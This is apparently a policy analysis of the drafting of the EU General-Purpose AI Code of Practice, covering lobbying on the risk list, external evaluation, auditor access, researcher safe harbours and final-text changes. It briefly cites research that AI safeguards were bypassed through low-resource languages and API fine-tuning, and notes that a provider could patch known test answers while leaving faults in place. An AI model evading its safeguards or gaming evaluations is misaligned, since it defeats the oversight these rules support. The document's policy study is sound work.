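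Research that compares models is more useful here, and one example was available before the first draft. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), by Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King, tested how language models judged speakers based on texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. Larger models showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more of this covert kind.

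That evidence is much closer to what the legal test requires, since it suggests that one form of discrimination can get worse as models grow. It would still not have settled the matter, because size is only a rough measure of capability, the models were older than those the Code was meant for, and a prejudice about an American dialect may have no close equivalent in European hiring. A study designed for the legal test would have given the same realistic decisions to several generations of models and estimated how much discrimination each would cause at the scale employers or banks would use it. The chairs do not mention any such study, for or against, in the notes on the risk list.

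Some providers argued that discrimination was especially difficult to measure in a model before someone had built it into a product. The signatories of the joint letter answered that MLCommons, an engineering consortium, had already produced a taxonomy of hazards for general-purpose models. The chairs had also put discrimination on the mandatory list in their second draft, where they said they chose risks partly by asking whether a provider could meaningfully assess them and whether anyone had shown how. Tests for loss of control, by comparison, were still immature.

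### What Google and Microsoft asked for

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation of industry lobbying on the Code, which Euronews (2025) covered on 30 April. *Coded for Privileged Access* reported that Google and Microsoft had sent member states confidential papers asking, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The campaigners concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions.

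A document in the German parliament's lobby register makes that conclusion more likely and rather less surprising. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (2025) is a seven-page paper, marked confidential, in which unnamed providers give "shared feedback" on the second draft. Google's German subsidiary, registrant R001794 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025), sent it to Germany's digital ministry on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens*, 2025). If several companies copied from a common paper of this kind, we would expect identical sentences, but it is not established whether the papers that the campaigners saw came from this one.

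The providers argued that discrimination was not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and that it depended heavily on context and on decisions about how to deploy a finished system. The chairs later gave similar reasons. But the first argument comes straight from the Act, which weakens the similarity as evidence that the providers influenced the chairs.

The paper also complicates the campaigners' account. In it, the providers wrote that they wanted discrimination removed "as suggested in the open questions raised by the Chairs" on the feedback form. If they described the form correctly, the chairs were at least considering the move by the time they asked for comments on the second draft, though industry complaints about the first draft may have prompted the question.

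Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was invited to the provider workshops, objected to the drafts partly because of costs, but it also wanted a different list of risks from the one Google and Microsoft were asking for. It published its comments on the first draft on 12 December as Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024). A short summary called the part on systemic risk concerning for smaller developers and asked for "more attention to immediate large-scale risks". The second draft came out a week later and kept discrimination on the list. After the third draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) complained that the chairs had enshrined two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk while reducing transparency.

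### The protests

The joint letter went to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, after the third draft was published. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19, CDT's European office, The Future Society and several academics. They wrote that companies would now choose which rights risks to investigate, when they should be required to look for them. They also expected firms that build on the models to receive less information, since a provider could say it had nothing to share about a risk it hadn't chosen to investigate.

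The letter was less accurate about what had changed. It treats child sexual abuse material and intimate images as newly downgraded, but both were already outside the mandatory list in the second draft. The chairs had weakened a duty to consider those two risks, and discrimination was the only risk they removed from the mandatory list between December and March.

The chairs had also given a practical reason in an online explainer. They wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter's signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse content. A code built on them would then have the same gaps. This seems to me the letter's best point, and it doesn't depend on how one reads the legal definition.

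Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen separately in late March. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* counts seven of them, while Corporate Europe Observatory counts eight current and former members. They expressed "great concern" and objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". That overstates the change, because companies still had to assess any such risk that met the two conditions. As negotiators, they could say with some authority that they had meant the definition to cover these risks, but their intent is only a guide to reading the definition, which also contains the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

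### What the final appendix restored

Appendix 1.1 of the final text lists five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. Measure 2.1 requires companies to consider all five when they identify systemic risks. Under the third draft, companies had to consult the equivalent list only "as appropriate", so the final version restores a firmer duty to consider these risks.

The final Code does not restore discrimination to the mandatory list, now Appendix 1.4, which has the same four risks as in March. Fundamental rights play a small part in that list, through harmful manipulation. Appendix 1.2 also keeps the Act's conditions for a systemic risk, including that it be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. A company can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that older models discriminate just as much, and skip the full assessment it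 would have to carry out for the risk of cyberattacks.

Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise and doubt that companies or the AI Office will give much attention to risks outside the four mandatory ones. The reference to the EU market may also cause difficulty, because an insult to someone's dignity has no obvious market value. They argue that fundamental rights should count because they are part of how the EU builds its market, but concede that the wording is not conclusive.

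### Lobbying, law or evidence?

The documents best support the legal reading. In their change note, the chairs say they "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The AI Office had also added a box to the second draft warning that the meaning of systemic risk must be the same for all providers and that the list might belong in its own guidelines. The chairs received their legal advice from that office, so they had reason to be careful about a category that might not fit the definition.

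The law doesn't explain the timing. The definition was the same in December, when the chairs put specificity first among their considerations for choosing risks and still made discrimination mandatory. Between then and March, they began to apply the definition more strictly. Large companies, whose signatures the Code depended on, asked for that during those weeks. On discrimination, the chairs did what the companies asked and gave similar grounds. They did not grant every request, however. The same position paper called for deleting the measure on protecting stored model weights, but the third draft still requires that protection.

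I think the definition gave the chairs a respectable reason to remove discrimination, and that pressure from companies made them more willing to use it. Evidence about the harm probably had little effect, since the chairs agreed it was serious. The replies to the chairs' open question would show how many other respondents wanted the same change, but the Commission has kept them confidential.

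## What became of independent external evaluation?

Companies also objected to having independent outsiders assess their models before release, but the chairs kept that requirement in all three drafts and the final Code. The chairs did change when it applies, how a company can avoid it and how much the outsiders get to see.

### The rule in four texts

| Text | When outsiders must assess a model before release | When a company can do without them | What they get to see |
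|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Before deployment, to a "sufficient" extent | Not settled | Enough for rigorous work |
| Second draft | If the company cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise to assess it | If neither condition applies, or a search in good faith finds nobody qualified | Enough for rigorous work; companies would work towards opening the model's internals to more evaluators |
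| Third draft | For every systemic risk the company has identified, from 2 November 2025 | If the model is safely derived from another or similarly safe, or a search fails | Enough to assess the risks effectively, in some cases including the weights |
| Final text | For each systemic risk, but only through model evaluations | If the model is similarly safe or safer for that risk, or a search fails | As appropriate: internal computations, raw outputs, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards |

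The third draft differs less from the second in substance than it appears to. It looks far stricter because it makes outside assessment the rule and then lists exceptions, but the European Commission's second draft already required outside assessment unless a company could show that its model was no riskier than one on the market. The third draft was even looser in one respect, since a company no longer needed outsiders merely because it lacked expertise of its own.

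The chairs made similarity harder to prove. In the second draft, a company could compare its model with any systemic-risk model on the EU market. The European Commission's third draft required the other model to have gone through the Code's risk process or been available before 2 May 2025, and to have no known serious flaws. The company also had to know enough about that model's design and safeguards, which would usually rule out a rival's closed model. The new model could not score higher than the other model on any relevant benchmark. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed the change because companies would find it harder to exclude themselves, but thought the draft's safeguards as a whole had become considerably weaker since November.

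The final text, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), narrows the duty again by having companies compare models one risk at a time. Suppose a new model is much better than its predecessor at hacking but no better at biology. The third draft would have required outside assessors for every systemic risk the company had identified, but the final text lets it claim an exemption for biological weapons and bring in outsiders only for cyber offence.

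External evaluators also have a narrower role in the final text. Under the third draft, they would have carried out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", which could have covered a company's scenarios and its reasoning about safeguards. Appendix 3.5 of the final text requires only external model evaluations, and the company decides what the results mean.

The exemption for similar models also has a weakness. A company may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, and a model that has passed the whole process can serve as the reference for the next one. Several small gains could therefore add up to a large one without any outsider testing the model. The company also runs the benchmarks for each comparison, so whether outsiders must test the model depends on the company's own assessment.

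### Why a company's own tests may not be enough

Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, compare internal testing to writing and grading your own exam. They argue that this is a particular problem with general-purpose models because testers have so much freedom in choosing their methods. EU law already requires outside checks of very large online platforms, medical devices and some machines, and they ask why it should treat AI models more leniently.

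They also cite the scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as proof that profit can corrupt internal controls. But Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors, who approved their accounts for years. These two cases support having auditors who are independent as well as external. Under the Code, the company chooses its evaluators, so the same conflict of interest could arise.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It lists flaws that outside researchers found in models after release. For example, people could get round safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, or remove them by fine-tuning a model through the company's own interface. The paper adds that in-house teams may be too small and too uniform to represent a product's users around the world.

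These findings show that companies miss flaws in their models. They are better evidence for giving researchers access after release than for requiring assessment beforehand, because the researchers were working with released models, which are also the paper's subject. Nobody knows how many of the flaws a few outsiders would have found in the weeks before a launch.

### How much does an auditor need to see?

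Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access and contrast it with *black-box* access, in which auditors can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With *grey-box* access, which falls between the two, auditors can also see some internal information, such as the model's probabilities for the next word.

Black-box auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they may miss rare failures. They also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, they cannot tell whether the model cannot produce the answer, was trained to refuse, or sits behind a filter that blocked it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief does not get the filter. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place.

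Casper and colleagues support these points with many other studies, but they did not give two teams different access to the same model and compare their findings. Their paper therefore shows which methods deeper access makes possible, but not how many more dangers a typical audit would uncover with that access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) asks for less. It argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it shows how the system behaves, works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers are compatible. The later paper discusses when an audit needs more than the minimum, and the final Code lets the company decide this by using the words "as appropriate".

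### Why researchers want legal protection

Outside researchers often use ordinary accounts, and AI companies' terms of service forbid much of what safety testing involves. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers therefore avoid the most sensitive subjects or share their findings only with close contacts. Companies run access programmes for researchers, but people with connections to the company seem more likely to be admitted. This account comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it shows what kinds of problem occur but gives little indication of how common they are.

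They propose a legal safe harbour that would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. They also propose a technical safe harbour that would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities or non-profits vouch for the researchers.

In the first draft, the chairs mentioned only assurances of non-retaliation. Few respondents objected, and in the second draft the chairs added a "so-called safe harbour regime" for testing after release, with a target of giving evaluators access within 30 days. Companies objected to the phrase "non-restrictive access", so the chairs clarified in the third draft that access through an API (the interface that lets other software send requests to a model) was enough. In return, companies would offer free research credits and access to versions without certain safeguards.

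The final text keeps most of this. An "adequate number" of evaluators get free access after release, again unless the model is similarly safe, and the company may not retaliate legally or technically over their tests or publications. The company can delay publication by 30 business days (about six weeks), or longer in exceptional cases. The third draft allowed 30 calendar days, and one of the second draft's KPIs allowed 60.

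But the promise appears to cover only evaluators the company has selected under its own published criteria. A doctoral student who finds a flaw through an ordinary account may have no protection, although Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal largely for such researchers. They had called company access programmes "an inadequate substitute for independent research access".

### The providers' objections

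Companies feared that mandatory assessment would amount to prior approval of their models. The chairs replied in the second draft that a company had to submit the results only when it released the model, and could disagree with them if it recorded the disagreement. This answers the objection, but it also means an evaluator who finds something alarming cannot stop the release.

Delay is a more practical concern. The final text gives 20 business days as an example of how long to advertise for evaluators, and treats the same period as long enough for most tests. Doing one after the other would take a company eight weeks. The Code expects companies to search early, and starting while the model is still in training can save much of that time.

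Companies also said there were too few qualified evaluators. From the second draft onwards, the chairs let a company proceed without outside evaluators if it had searched for them in good faith and found none. The third draft added a grace period until November 2025. Soder and Oueslati accepted such an exemption, but argued that a firm duty would help solve the shortage because new testing organisations would know they had customers. A loose exemption weakens that effect. Under the final text, a company without outside evaluators must count their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it chooses how much weight to give this.

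Access to a model's internals creates a risk of theft, and the chairs accepted this in every version of the Code that mentions such access. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like on a model without being able to copy its weights, or having them work in a secure room. They also note that Google made a broader objection when it lobbied on the draft AI Act in 2021, claiming there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Under the third draft, a company could reject any evaluator who would not agree to protect its trade secrets, even if no other evaluator was available.

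The legal objection is harder to answer. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that the AI Act does not provide for external audits. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not specify who must do them. Recital 114 mentions internal *or* independent external testing, as appropriate, which a company could read as a free choice. The chairs relied on the same recital when, in the second draft, they limited the duty of external testing to certain cases. Their reading is defensible, because "as appropriate" suggests that internal testing will sometimes be insufficient, but the recital does not specify when.

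### Did research keep the rule alive?

The best evidence of influence is for the comments, which belong to the second grade because the chairs explain the change themselves. In the second draft, the chairs write that they revised the rule to address the concerns of both providers, who worried about strict mandates, and other stakeholders, who continued to "strongly emphasise" mandatory testing, but they mention no study. Advocates of outside testing therefore probably helped to preserve the requirement, and companies probably helped to narrow it, but it is impossible to tell how much either side relied on research.

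Among the studies, the evidence of influence is strongest for the paper on safe harbours. It appeared on 5 March 2024, six months before the opening consultation closed, and proposed "a legal and technical safe harbor". The first draft of the Code does not use the term, the second includes a safe harbour, and the third has a "legal and technical safe harbour regime". Rishi Bommasani, one of the vice-chairs, co-authored the paper. Security researchers had used the term "safe harbour" for years, but the pairing of legal and technical protection is more distinctive. This is evidence of the third grade, though the match is with a published paper and nobody has shown that it was also a submission.

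The evidence that Casper and colleagues influenced the Code is weaker. Their paper was public from January 2024, but the vocabulary it shares with the second draft, "grey- and white-box access", is standard in software testing and may not have come from the paper. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* came out in October 2024, in time for comments on the first draft, but had no visible effect.

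Soder and Oueslati published their statement on 20 March 2025, ten days before the last comment window closed. They wanted companies to search for four weeks before claiming that no assessor was available. The third draft had suggested advertising for at least two weeks, and the final text suggests 20 business days, which matches their four weeks. Their statement may have prompted the change, but the chairs had already used 20 business days in the third draft as an example of adequate testing time and may simply have reused that figure. The chairs did not accept the larger proposal to make a failed search the only exemption.

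### Reactions to the finished rule

Soder and Prović wrote in July 2025 that the Code requires external evaluations "under specific circumstances". Those circumstances will usually apply to a leading company's new flagship model, which is meant to outperform its predecessors. The exemption from external evaluation is more useful for smaller models and minor updates.

Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, welcomed the requirement in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published just before the duties took effect in August 2025. It had taken part in all four working groups and found most of its recommendations in the final text, but it still asked for more detailed guidance on external evaluation before and after release, including "robust safe harbor provisions". The Code leaves open how many evaluators are adequate, when they need to see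 a model's internals, and whether researchers outside a company's programme have any protection.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) criticise the Act and the Code more broadly. They warn that leaving so much to providers' discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They also argue that the Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release. If they are right, both problems could affect the exemption for similarly safe models, because the provider makes the comparison, largely using tests from before release.

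## What changed between the last comment deadline and the July 2025 text?

After comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, the chairs spent another 102 days rewriting the safety and security rules without publishing a further draft. Outsiders can therefore compare only the third draft of 11 March with the text of 10 July. If a clause disappeared, the chairs may have cut it in April because of the written comments or in the last week because one company objected, and much of the criticism of this period depends on which it was.

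### Meetings, a letter and a missed deadline

After the deadline, consultation continued only in meetings. In the European Commission's third draft, the chairs said they would draw on workshops with providers and working-group meetings as well as the written survey. The Commission also arranged workshops for member states and planned extra ones for civil society and for firms that build on the models. Most people at these meetings had no text newer than the March draft to discuss.

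The US Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code, Kroet reported for Euronews on 30 April in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. A Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving the letter earlier that week. Vice-President JD Vance had already sharply criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February, according to the Chatham House commentary *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

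The letter had no formal role in the drafting, and Kroet does not report that it asked for particular changes. It may have made the Commission more eager to avoid a quarrel with American companies. But those companies were already asking for looser rules, so nobody can separate the letter's effect from that of their requests.

By the end of April the Commission was preparing people for a delay. On 28 April it declined to say whether it would meet the legal deadline of 2 May. A consultation paper on its guidelines for general-purpose models gave May or June as the likely date for the Code. In an email to participants, the AI Office promised the text only "ahead of August 2025".

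Missing the deadline had little immediate effect, because the duties on providers did not apply until 2 August. But as that date approached, the Commission increasingly needed a code that companies would sign. In early July the heads of leading European companies called for a two-year pause in applying the Act and the Code, but the Commission refused.

### Who saw the closing text?

On 30 June, ten days before the Code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that these companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and received the latest version of the text, which other participants had not seen.

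Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a principal adviser at the Commission, so he may have been well informed. Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, which had signed the joint letter against the third draft's risk list, and had argued in March for stricter rules on outside assessment. Both wanted a stronger Code. In their article, they do not name the companies that received the text or say how they knew.

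A second account came from five members of the European Parliament. After the code was published, they complained that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed at the last minute and those on risk assessment and mitigation to be weakened, as Andrews reported for a privacy professionals' association in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that Parliament had not been consulted on these changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

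The two accounts differ on how many companies saw the text, and the members' use of "reportedly" suggests that they had not seen proof either. Both accounts may come from the same source. Together they make it likely that some providers saw a late version, but they do not establish which companies did, when, or what those companies asked for.

In April, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. He was replying to the campaign groups' report on lobbying, in which they complained that 15 US companies had attended the workshops for providers, while other participants could do little more than vote for questions with emojis. This is the Commission's best-known denial, but it does not address the accusation about the closing text, which nobody had yet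 made.

There is a reasonable case for consulting providers late, because they have to carry out the measures and a clause that no company can apply protects nobody. An engineer who reads a near-final text can also spot a mistake that the drafters have missed. The Act gives providers a larger part in drawing up a code than it gives civil society. When the Code came out, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", and invited all providers to adhere to it.

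This justifies showing providers the text, but not withholding it from everyone else. Researchers can also spot mistakes, including deletions that open loopholes. The AI Office could have given all registered participants a week with the same version, a small part of the 102 days.

Nemitz and Oueslati also explain why the companies had so much influence. Some in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, so a company could bargain by threatening not to. Meta had announced in February, before the third draft existed, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission should call the companies' bluff, because it could give the Code general validity without their signatures, making it the official way of complying.

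That threat was probably weaker than they suggest. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), general validity makes following the Code a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but does not create a presumption that a company following it complies. A company that preferred its own method could still have tried to defend it.

The companies' behaviour after publication does not show clearly whether they had seen the text early. *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*, by Stieffatre for Agence Europe, reported one day later that Meta, Google and OpenAI all said they were still studying the text. That would be a little odd if they had already read it in full, though their lawyers would want to check the published version anyway. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, was fairly positive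 and welcomed better protection of trade secrets. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, still called the Code "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", so if the large companies did see the text early, they did not get everything they wanted.

### The two texts compared

The third draft had 16 commitments on systemic risk, divided into 62 measures. The final chapter has 10 commitments and roughly half as many measures. Freshfields describes this as consolidation, with much of the technical content moved to appendices, but also finds several substantive changes.

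| Subject | Third draft | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | In place within four weeks of notifying the AI Office of a model; yearly check of its adequacy | Same four weeks, and approved at least two weeks before release; updated at least yearly | Slightly stricter |
| Updates to Model Reports | After a material change in risk | Also every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Stricter |
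| Risk tiers | Based on capabilities, tendencies, outcomes or estimates of risk | Based on capabilities, with safety margins | Simpler |
| Rigour and elicitation | Detailed measures in the main text | Shorter rules in an appendix | Mainly simpler |
| Similar models | Two categories, "safely derived" and "similarly safe" | One category, which also excuses a company from publishing | Looser |
| Protection of model weights | At least RAND's level SL3 or equivalent | A security goal that the company sets and justifies | Looser |
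| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment | Part of the commitment on responsibility and risk culture | Less prominent |
| Records | Kept for 12 months after the model's retirement; incident records for three years | Kept for ten years after release; incident records for five years | Mostly stricter |

The final text has no change notes, so the chairs' reasons are much harder to find than in March. In the third draft, the chairs wrote that they would move explanatory material out of the measures and that they expected to streamline the commitment on adequacy assessments again, which explains some of the simplification. They did not announce any of the other changes in the table, and neither Freshfields nor the critics quote a reason from the chairs for those changes.

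### Where the duties became stricter

The most surprising change is the return of the six-month cycle. Providers had complained about fixed intervals, and in March the chairs replaced them with a duty to update a Model Report when the risk had materially changed. (A Model Report is the document in which a company tells the AI Office how it assessed a model and why it considers the risk acceptable.) In July the chairs kept that duty but also required companies to update the report at least every six months for any model they count among their most capable and are still developing.

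The company can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it expects to release a more capable model within a month, or if it can show that the model is at least as safe as at the last report.

The first exception removes some of the benefit because, as Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey suggests, a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. A company with an unchanged model has no fixed date for checking whether this has happened. It still has to monitor the model after release and update the report if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold.

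Companies also have to keep their records for longer in most cases. A company that releases a model in September 2025 and retires it two years later could have destroyed the documentation in September 2028 under the third draft, but has to keep it until September 2035 under the final text. An investigator who suspects in 2030 that the model contributed to some harm could still find out how the company had tested it.

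Freshfields mentions two smaller additions. A company must assess whether the model's overall risk is acceptable, in addition to assessing each risk separately. Its safeguards must also withstand attempts to defeat them, such as fine-tuning the model or writing prompts to get round its refusals. The third draft had already asked companies to consider how robust their safeguards were, so the second addition mostly strengthens an existing expectation.

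### Where they became looser

The largest loss, at least for anyone interested in the influence of research, is the RAND baseline. The third draft made RAND's SL3 the minimum protection for unreleased model weights, but in the final text SL3 is only an optional reference point. Each company now defines and justifies a security goal suited to its model and the attackers it expects, then meets that goal.

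In March the chairs set the security goal and let companies choose how to meet it. The July text lets each company set its own goal, but a company that does not use the standard security measures must show that its alternatives achieve the same objectives. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore prepare for different attackers, one for criminal gangs and the other for foreign intelligence services, and both could claim to follow the Code. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but the Code no longer sets a minimum level of security that the office can cite.

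The new rule has some advantages, since a single baseline can be too low for one model and too high for another. A company with a very dangerous model could have treated SL3 as sufficient for longer than it should. The final text also sensibly exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the chairs could have added this exemption and kept the minimum for all other models.

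The final text also loosened the treatment of similar models. It merges the third draft's two categories into one, "similarly safe or safer". Companies get several benefits for models in this category, including the exemption from external evaluation and a new exemption from publishing a summary of their framework and Model Report.

This fits the members of Parliament's complaint about lost transparency, though the earlier duty was also limited. The third draft required signatories to publish these summaries only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks", although Freshfields writes that it expected all signatories to publish them. A company could therefore already have argued that a minor model did not need a published summary. Under the new exemption, it no longer has to make that argument. The exemption also makes it harder to check whether two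 models are equally safe. The AI Office still receives a report, but a researcher who doubts the comparison may have no published account of the second model.

The final text may also have dropped a safeguard against risks that arise before release. The third draft required companies to send the AI Office an assessment within four weeks of notifying it of a new model, with forecasts of the model's capabilities and plans for testing. It also required updates during development if the risks were already significant, for instance because AI was making the company's researchers five times as productive. Providers had complained of too much paperwork, and the chairs had said they would simplify this part further. Freshfields describes no such reports in the final text. If they are gone, the AI Office will usually receive its first full account of a model's risks at about the time of release.

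The change on whistleblowers is harder to judge. Soder and Prović write that the final text only refers to the existing EU whistleblower directive, which probably would not protect the many employees concerned who work in the United States. That seems too strong, since Freshfields lists guarantees against retaliation among the ways a company must promote a healthy risk culture.

The third draft had a separate commitment on whistleblowing, under which companies would not retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks. The chairs called this requirement "modest". They had derived it from the AI Act partly because the EU Whistleblower Directive does not cover providers with fewer than 50 employees. The final text seems to keep some protection but gives it a less prominent place. It is uncertain how much a worker in California could rely on it, because companies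 make the Code's commitments to the European regulator and the Code gives workers no obvious right to sue.

### Tiers, rigour and elicitation

The rules closest to evaluation research changed less in substance. In the third draft, a company could define its risk tiers by what a model can do or tends to do, the harm it might cause or a numerical estimate of risk. Freshfields describes the tiers in the final text as based on capabilities, with safety margins for uncertainty about future developments, test methods and safeguards. The final text seems to leave a company some room to use other criteria, as the third draft did for risks outside the mandatory four.

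Defining tiers by capability is simpler, and it agrees with Koessler and colleagues' 2024 advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But most companies already defined their thresholds this way, so the chairs may have been following either the research or the industry. The drawback is that such tiers don't account for how many people are likely to misuse the model.

The rules on rigour and elicitation changed mainly in where they appear. The third draft included long lists of examples, and the chairs had marked much of the explanation of rigour to be moved to the recitals "to make the final Code easier to read". The final text puts the detail in an appendix. The rules still require internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and enough elicitation to avoid underestimating the model. Freshfields does not list either subject among the substantive changes, but a law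 firm's summary is limited evidence because its readers are more likely to care about filing deadlines than about statistical power.

### Could new research still have reached the chairs?

The chairs had time to read new work. The third draft's glossary takes a definition from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which came out after a comment deadline. A paper from April or May 2025 could also have influenced the final text, but it could not be submitted through a survey, so a chair would have had to notice it or someone would have had to raise it at a meeting.

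There is no good evidence that late research changed the final text. The text has no change notes connecting new rules with new findings, and the chairs' confidentiality declarations make it hard for them to explain their choices. The changes don't point to late research either. The tiers agree with a paper from 2024 and the six-month updates with one from 2023, and the chairs could have read both before they wrote the first draft. On security, the chairs moved away from the research they had used in March.

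The effect of political pressure is easier to trace. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Andrews that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft, but that providers had also "obtained important concessions". He had an interest in claiming success, but the final appendix does restore a firmer duty to consider risks to fundamental rights. Nobody has publicly claimed similar influence for a study from these months.

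### Who signed, and what happened next

The AI Office and the AI Board found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025. Most of the large American developers accepted it. Soder and Prović listed OpenAI and Mistral as signatories on 17 July, and by 6 August Chatham House reported that Anthropic had signed and Google had committed to sign. Google's Kent Walker still warned that the Code risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". Meta refused to sign, as it had announced in February, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the most advanced models in Europe.

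Nemitz and Oueslati had predicted that companies would complain and then comply, which is roughly what happened. The evidence for their prediction would be stronger if the companies had signed the March text, which lacked the later concessions. Those concessions did not persuade Meta. They may have persuaded some of the companies that signed, or those companies may have signed anyway to avoid closer scrutiny.

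According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order their recall. A company that released a new model in September 2025 could therefore have owed its first six-month update in March 2026, before the AI Office could punish it for failing to deliver one. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

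These powers matter more under the final text than they would have under the March draft. The final text lets a company set its own security goal and decide for itself that a model is similarly safe, so someone has to be able to judge whether its justifications are good. Soder and Prović thought the AI Office's first challenge would be to build the staff and technical expertise it needed to use its powers.

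Chatham House suggested that the AI Office work with the Code's drafters on a public report about the drafting process, covering lobbying and which meetings should be open or closed. The AI Office could also encourage a revision of the Code as technology and standards develop. No revised version appears to have been published by early October 2026, although the amending law of July 2026 changed the procedure for approving codes. Under the preamble to the third draft, companies would have to sign any update before it bound them, so a stricter version would give them another chance to bargain.

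## Where did academic and civil-society input arrive too late, and why?

Academics and campaign groups who wanted a different Code could be late in four ways. They could miss the August 2024 registration deadline, publish their work after a comment window had closed, comment in time but on a structure that the chairs had already settled, or get a hearing when only minor changes were still possible. Starting earlier could have helped those who missed a deadline, but not an organisation that took part from the beginning and got its own workshop with the chairs only in spring 2025.

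### The August deadline

Registration closed on 25 August 2024, 81 days before the first draft came out. A researcher who read that draft in November and saw that their own work was relevant could no longer register, and the open consultation had ended on 18 September. The registration deadline also fell in August, when universities are harder to reach.

It is hard to find anyone whom this deadline kept out. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two campaign groups that investigated access to the drafting in April 2025, collected many complaints about the process but mention nobody who registered too late. They report that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Most of the other 600 were probably people taking part in their own name rather than applicants the office had turned away, since individual experts and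 academics made up more than two-thirds of the opening plenary, according to Caroli's analysis for CSIS.

The timetable may still have favoured those already following EU policy closely. In August 2024, two lawyers made ten recommendations for the drafting on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group for technology companies. Their paper, *The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024), asked the AI Office to keep providers' input "clearly differentiated" from everyone else's and to hold predictable rounds of meetings with providers.

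The AI Office gave providers their own workshops, starting on 23 October. The paper may not have been the reason, since the Act already gives providers a larger part in drawing up a code. But CCIA was arguing about procedure before drafting began, while the best-documented complaints from civil society date from spring 2025, when little of the procedure could still be changed.

### Research on a moving text

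Researchers could study a draft only once it was published, and participants never had more than 27 days to comment on one. For the third draft, they had 19. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites that draft but came out in May, at least a month after the last comment window closed. It examines outside reviewers who check whether a company is following its own safety framework. This was highly relevant because the Code lets companies write many of their own limits into those frameworks.

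By May, the chairs could learn of the paper only if one of them came across it or somebody raised it at a meeting. The final text shows no clear sign of its influence.

Uuk and colleagues' preprint missed the first comment window by a smaller margin, although the manuscript was ready in time. Researchers have good reasons for not circulating results before a paper is ready, but a few weeks of polishing could make them miss a whole round. They did better with work on questions the chairs would have to face whatever the draft said. RAND's security levels, for example, were published before drafting began, so they were available when the chairs needed them.

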